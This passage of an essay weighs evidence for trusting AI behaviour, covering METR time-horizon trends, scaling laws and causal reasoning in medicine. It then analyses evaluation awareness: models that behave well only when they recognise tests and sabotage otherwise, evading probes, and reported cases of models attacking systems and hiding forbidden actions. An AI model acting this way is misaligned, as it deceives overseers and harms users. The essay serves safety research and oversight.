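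The estimated rate is otherwise fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons are much less certain, and would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as individual testers typically differ.

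How long the faster growth will last depends on its cause. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) suggests that companies were rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once such training takes up a sizeable share of their computing power. If better models instead speed up the research that produces the next ones, growth could stay fast or become faster still. METR investigated Anthropic's internal research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on the company's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of this acceleration to the use of AI in research but called the figure very uncertain. This acceleration came too late to explain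 the speed-up of 2024, and outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the public report.

The trend may not extend to other kinds of work either. For a November 2026 update, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI to argue that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than the chart suggests. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to mark the answers. If he is right, the chart can be accurate for tasks like METR's and still mislead anyone who uses it to predict how well models will do research.

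### Correlation and mechanism in medicine

Doctors also have to decide when a regularity is reliable enough to act on. In 2007, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a causal claim in the health sciences takes both evidence that the supposed cause and effect are correlated and evidence that a mechanism connects them.

Evidence of a correlation and evidence of a mechanism can each mislead without the other. Barometer readings are correlated with storms but don't cause them. In the 1980s, doctors relied on a plausible mechanism when they gave drugs such as flecainide to heart-attack survivors with irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predict sudden death and the drugs suppress them. In a later large randomised trial, 63 of the 755 patients on flecainide or a similar drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

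Critics of the thesis point to treatments that doctors adopted long before anyone understood how they worked. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't show until 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Defenders reply that the thesis requires evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. A good randomised trial can supply this evidence, because it leaves few other explanations for a difference between the groups. This reply answers the counterexample, but it makes evidence about the details of a mechanism optional whenever a good trial is available.

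The thesis helps explain why scaling laws are a better basis for prediction than the time-horizon trend. Researchers set a model's size and training data and observe how the loss changes, much as in a trial. The time-horizon trend relates ability to the date, which only stands in for causes such as spending and research effort, so the trend can change whenever one of those causes does.

Even a real causal effect may not hold in a new population. Daniel Steel discusses this problem in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Researchers who test a chemical on rats may want to infer its effect on people from the mechanism they find in the rats. This works only if the mechanism is the same in people. But if the researchers already knew enough about people to be sure of that, they would have little need to test rats. Philosophers call this the extrapolator's circle.

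Steel's solution is to study the mechanism fully in the animal and then compare the species only at the stages where they are likely to differ. Aflatoxin, a poison from mould on nuts and grain, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. The important difference is how the liver processes the poison, and people seem to resemble rats more than mice in this respect. Researchers can therefore learn which animal is the better guide without tracing the whole mechanism in people.

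The same approach could work for trained models. Suppose researchers find that a direction in a small model produces flattery through a particular group of attention heads. They don't need to repeat the whole investigation in a larger model if they can find the corresponding direction there and check that changing it affects the flattery. But the approach doesn't help with the main use of scaling laws, which is making predictions about a model before training it. A company can't examine that model the way a toxicologist can examine people.

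### When to rely on a regularity

A developer can rely on a regularity without believing any account of its cause, much as van Fraassen thinks we can accept a theory without believing all of it. This is reasonable if researchers have tested the regularity under widely varied conditions, the developer uses it within the range they tested, predictions made from it in advance have been correct, and somebody would notice if it stopped holding.

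Varied testing should include changes that seem irrelevant. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on other kinds of text. The exponent that relates the best model size to computing power was 0.50 on web text and 0.53 on computer code, compared with 0.49 on their main data. This is good evidence that the balance between size and text doesn't depend much on the kind of text. But all these models predicted one token after another. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that instead fill in many missing tokens at once. The exponents were similar, but the best use of a given amount of computing power required 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend.

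Companies use scaling laws to plan models larger than any they have trained, so they can't keep strictly to the tested range, but they can limit how far they go beyond it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula matched their data well when it was fitted to all the runs. When it was fitted only to runs that used less computing power, it predicted the larger runs less accurately, and its errors grew with the gap in computing power. For a behaviour such as flattery, the gap may be in subject matter rather than size. If a company has measured how often its chatbot flatters people about their essays, it can expect a similar rate for new essays, but it should measure flattery about business plans separately.

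Predictions made in advance are valuable because anyone can fit a curve to results they have already seen. They are most informative when the forecaster states a range. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes a forecast that its author, who works at METR, made in January 2026 using the long-run trend. The forecast was a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February, and the author concluded that the forecast was much too low. Because the forecast was specific, one new model was enough to cast doubt on the old rate.

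However, that estimate of 12 hours had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Of the 31 longest tasks in the revised set, only five had human times that were measured rather than estimated. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do almost all of it. Growth could then have sped up or slowed down without the chart clearly showing it. METR has since added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these abilities as getting harder to measure.

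A scaling law's failure is easier to notice, because every finished training run gives a loss to compare with the prediction. But the loss may be a poor guide to the behaviour people care about. Hoffmann and colleagues had Chinchilla and Gopher each write 25,000 passages without a prompt, and an automatic classifier rated how toxic the passages were on a scale from 0 to 1. Chinchilla was clearly the better model, yet its average rating was 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher. A developer who wants to predict harmful behaviour therefore has to measure it directly, which is harder if the model can recognise when someone is testing it.

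## Relying on observed behaviour in decisions about safety

Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use "evaluation awareness". A model can have it without any wish to deceive. For example, training may have linked certain cues, such as an invented company name or a password left in plain sight, to the answers that testers reward. The awareness is harmless unless it changes the model's behaviour, in which case a long record of passed tests may be a poor guide to what the model will do in ordinary use.

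### Two models with the same test record

Suppose that a company tests a coding assistant for sabotage, meaning hidden damage to a customer's software. On the "general" hypothesis, the assistant tends to behave well everywhere and never sabotages anything. On the "selective" hypothesis, it behaves well whenever it recognises a test but sabotages 10% of its other tasks. The company is initially 90% confident in the general hypothesis, so the odds in its favour are 9 to 1. After n passed tests, Bayes' rule gives

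$$\frac{p(\text{general}\mid n\text{ passes})}{p(\text{selective}\mid n\text{ passes})}=\frac{p(\text{general})}{p(\text{selective})}\times\left(\frac{p(\text{pass}\mid\text{general})}{p(\text{pass}\mid\text{selective})}\right)^{n}$$

If the assistant recognises every test, it will pass them all under either hypothesis. The fraction in brackets is then 1, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 however many tests it passes. The company should still expect sabotage in about 1% of real tasks, because there is a 10% chance that the assistant sabotages 10% of them.

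The same tests are much better at detecting a model that misbehaves openly. An assistant that sabotaged 5% of its tasks, including tests, would have about a 0.6% chance of passing 100 tests in a row.

Passes also carry some information if a selective assistant fails to recognise some of the tests:

| Share of tests it recognises | Chance that it passes one test | Passes needed to raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 90 to 1 |
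|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 22 |
| 50% | 95% | 45 |
| 90% | 99% | 230 |
| 98% | 99.8% | 1,151 |
| All | 100% | No number is enough |

Even these numbers are too optimistic for many test sets, because they hold only if the assistant recognises each test independently of the others. Tests of one kind often share a template, so a model that recognises one may recognise them all. Suppose the company thinks that a selective assistant would be equally likely to recognise the whole set or none of it. A million passes would then only double the odds, to 18 to 1, because they rule out only a selective assistant that recognises none of the tests. The company could learn more from a few dozen tests without the shared cues than from another million of the same kind.

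Regulators have had a similar problem with cars. Software in some Volkswagen diesels detected the standard laboratory test and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test wouldn't have exposed the excess emissions. Researchers found them in 2014 by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving, before they knew anything about the software.

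Passing every test is a stable pattern, and it could have a shared internal cause whether an assistant behaves well in general or only in tests. In the second case, the cause might be one direction in the activations that detects tests and suppresses every kind of sabotage. Finding that a single internal state produces all of an assistant's good behaviour in tests would therefore be reassuring only if researchers also knew that the state was present in ordinary use.

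### What happens when models recognise tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate at which a model mentioned being tested in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. This increase is hard to interpret because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and behave no differently.

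A probe doesn't depend on what the model writes. Anthropic noticed that its model Claude Mythos was doing suspiciously well on tests that tempted it to cheat, and used a probe to check whether its activations represented being in a test. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, they did between 8% and 17% of the time. Anthropic and OpenAI measured different things on different tests, so this doesn't show that Mythos was less aware of being tested than OpenAI's model. Like any probe, this one could also detect information that had no effect on the model's answers.

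An earlier audit of another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, directly changed the model's internal state. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly found a misalignment rate of 0%. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic derived a direction for evaluation awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations during the tests. The misalignment rate then rose to roughly 8%.

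An experiment like this can separate the two hypotheses, because the general one predicts that removing the awareness will make no difference. How well it does so depends on the side effects of subtracting a direction. Suppose that 8 of 100 answers are bad after the subtraction, but subtracting random directions of the same size produces bad answers only 1% of the time. The result is about 20,000 times more probable under a selective hypothesis that predicts 8% than under a general one that predicts 1%. If random directions also produced bad answers 8% of the time, both hypotheses would predict 8% and the result would favour neither.

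Nanda and colleagues regard ruling out side effects as a core difficulty. Even if subtracting a direction has more effect than subtracting random ones, it might remove the model's general caution along with its awareness of tests. Researchers could check this by subtracting the direction in realistic conversations that the model doesn't take for tests, where the subtraction should change little if it affects only test awareness. The 8% for Sonnet 4.5 is therefore good evidence that the original 0% was misleading, but not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. The subtraction had also only partly solved the problem.

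Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often engage in "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what a test is for or how it will be scored. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, possibly because a model treats a warning in a test as part of a puzzle it has to solve. OpenAI thinks the gap depends partly on what the model takes the test to be measuring. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models, even though they tended to overstate how often each model would ignore a warning in real use.

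### How much of the mechanism can researchers find?

If test results leave the question open, researchers can look inside the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that this will produce a usable mechanistic explanation. They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. They also argue that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation people can grasp might have to fit into a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a text that short captured the model's behaviour, the model itself could probably have been much smaller. A short explanation also leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

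Critics of interpretability are also unimpressed by its record. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding a group of neurons in the Chinchilla model involved in one task, and those neurons did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders performed worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns on interpretability "roughly nonexistent". Three months later, Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the number of success stories was rising fast.

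The argument from size is convincing when applied to a complete explanation of a model, but much weaker when applied to a partial one. Nanda and colleagues mention the claim that a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. If so, removing the direction should make the model comply. In a model the size of Qwen2.5-14B, such a direction is a list of 5,120 numbers, about 10 kilobytes, and it could explain refusals without explaining anything else the model does. The worry about unusual cases remains, because refusals might depend on something else in a context nobody has tried.

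Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend looking inside models for patterns of activity spread across many neurons, then strengthening or weakening those patterns, for instance to make a model more honest. Such a pattern could be a shared internal cause if it passed the tests described earlier. Williams and colleagues argue that higher-level mechanisms are as real as lower-level ones, and so reject the charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist. Much of this dispute is therefore about how finely to divide a network.

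Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved towards a similar position. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely, partly because its progress had disappointed them. Backup mechanisms inside networks made the results of interventions hard to interpret, and sparse autoencoders still reproduced activations with significant errors. The team now judges methods by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks such as discovering a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model, and tries the simplest methods first. Despite years of work on sparse autoencoders, they were no better than a direction computed from one pair of prompts at suppressing evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5. Nanda and colleagues still consider complete reverse-engineering a reasonable bet for some researchers.

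Proxy tasks can mislead too. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it openly writes that it should lie. The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss real deception. In a comment on the announcement, a critic objects more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. Research that has to produce useful results within ten years may therefore miss the most important discoveries. That is a good reason for some people to keep studying complete mechanisms, but a company that has to decide about a release next month can only use methods that already work.

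Anthropic's interpretability team has made a comparable change and now puts more emphasis on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic science (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less revealing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Lindsey's team therefore wants to monitor activations directly.

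The team also investigates the root causes of unwanted behaviour, because Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. As with the theatre troupe's illnesses, each investigation concerns a particular event, so a general correlation isn't enough. Investigators can rerun the situation many times with one candidate cause removed, such as a sentence in the instructions or an internal direction, and see whether the bad action becomes rarer. They don't need to know the rest of the mechanism.

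Monitoring requires even less, because a probe could warn of sabotage by detecting something that merely accompanies it, as a smoke alarm detects a by-product of fire. The warning would be useful for as long as the two occurred together, but training can separate them. As Astral Codex Ten explains, if developers penalise a model during training for activations that match a probe, the model may learn to store the same information where the probe won't detect it.

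### Is reliability enough for trust?

Some philosophers think people can be justified in trusting a system that nobody understands in detail. In 2018, Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek argued this for computer simulations, which often have too many steps for anyone to follow. On their view, called computational reliabilism, scientists may trust a simulation's results if they come from a process that gives correct results most of the time. Evidence for this can come from checking the program, comparing its results with measurements or other models, looking at how well similar methods have worked, and consulting experts.

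Alex John London made a related argument about medical AI in 2019. He points out that treatments like aspirin worked long before anyone could explain them, and argues that doctors shouldn't reject an accurate but opaque system just because a less accurate one is easier to explain. But he says they should use such a system only for the tasks on which careful studies have validated it.

Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires a functional understanding of how a trained system works as a whole, and that explaining the system piece by piece doesn't provide that understanding.

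Reliabilism also has an older difficulty, the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out in 1998. Every process belongs to many types, and it may be reliable as an instance of one type but not of another. The same model produces everything the coding assistant writes, some of it in recognised tests and some in ordinary use. A perfect test record is evidence that the output in recognised tests is reliable, but customers depend on the output in ordinary use.

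This problem is less serious for London's medical examples. A tablet can't detect that it is part of a trial, so a good trial is a fair guide to its effect on similar patients. Reliability also seems a sound basis for trusting an AI system that can't distinguish a trial from real use, or whose results people can check as they use it. Kästner and Crook ask for more than is necessary in those cases. They may also be asking for more than anyone can deliver for a large model, since several mechanisms can fit the same experimental results. But if a system might be recognising its tests, people who rely on it should at least know whether this changes its behaviour.

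### Matching the evidence to the decision

Behavioural evidence has limits even if tests match ordinary use perfectly. After n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. We therefore need about 3 million trials without a failure to show that failures occur less than once in a million tasks. A company might run that many trials for short answers, but not for tasks that each take a week.

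Different kinds of evidence can make up for one another's weaknesses. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models. As Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions:

- Training did not reward it.
- Demanding tests don't draw it out.
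- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Evidence about training could change the initial odds between the general and selective hypotheses. Evidence from internal use could distinguish between them if the models don't mistake that use for a test. Passing tests that the models recognise would do neither.

The table applies these points to particular decisions. For some of them, behavioural evidence is enough, provided that the testing is varied and there is some way to notice failures. A partial internal cause is a part or state of the model that has been shown to affect the behaviour, even if the rest of the mechanism is unknown.

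| Decision | Evidence needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Using a chatbot to draft product descriptions | Behavioural evidence is enough | People read the drafts, and mistakes are cheap to correct. |
| Choosing the better behaved of two models | Behavioural evidence is usually enough | In OpenAI's study, models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use. A large difference in evaluation awareness could still reverse the order. |
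| Setting up an alarm for misbehaviour | Behavioural evidence is enough | The alarm only has to go off when misbehaviour occurs. Developers should recheck it on each new model and avoid training models against it. |
| Removing an unwanted trait | A partial internal cause is needed | Retraining can remove a trait from standard tests but leave it in other contexts, as has happened with emergent misalignment. |
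| Preventing a repeat of an incident | A partial internal cause is needed | The same bad action can have different causes, which call for different remedies. |
| Treating a perfect test record as evidence of good behaviour in use | A partial internal cause is needed, unless there is ample evidence from real use | A general and a selective model can have the same record. Changing the state that registers tests can separate them. |
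| Letting a model run a power grid unsupervised | Neither is enough | One failure could be disastrous, realistic trials are too few, and finding one cause of failure doesn't rule out others. Operators also need limits on what the model can do. |
| Approving a more capable model before anyone has trained it | Neither is enough | It may recognise tests that current models don't, and its behaviour may have different causes. |
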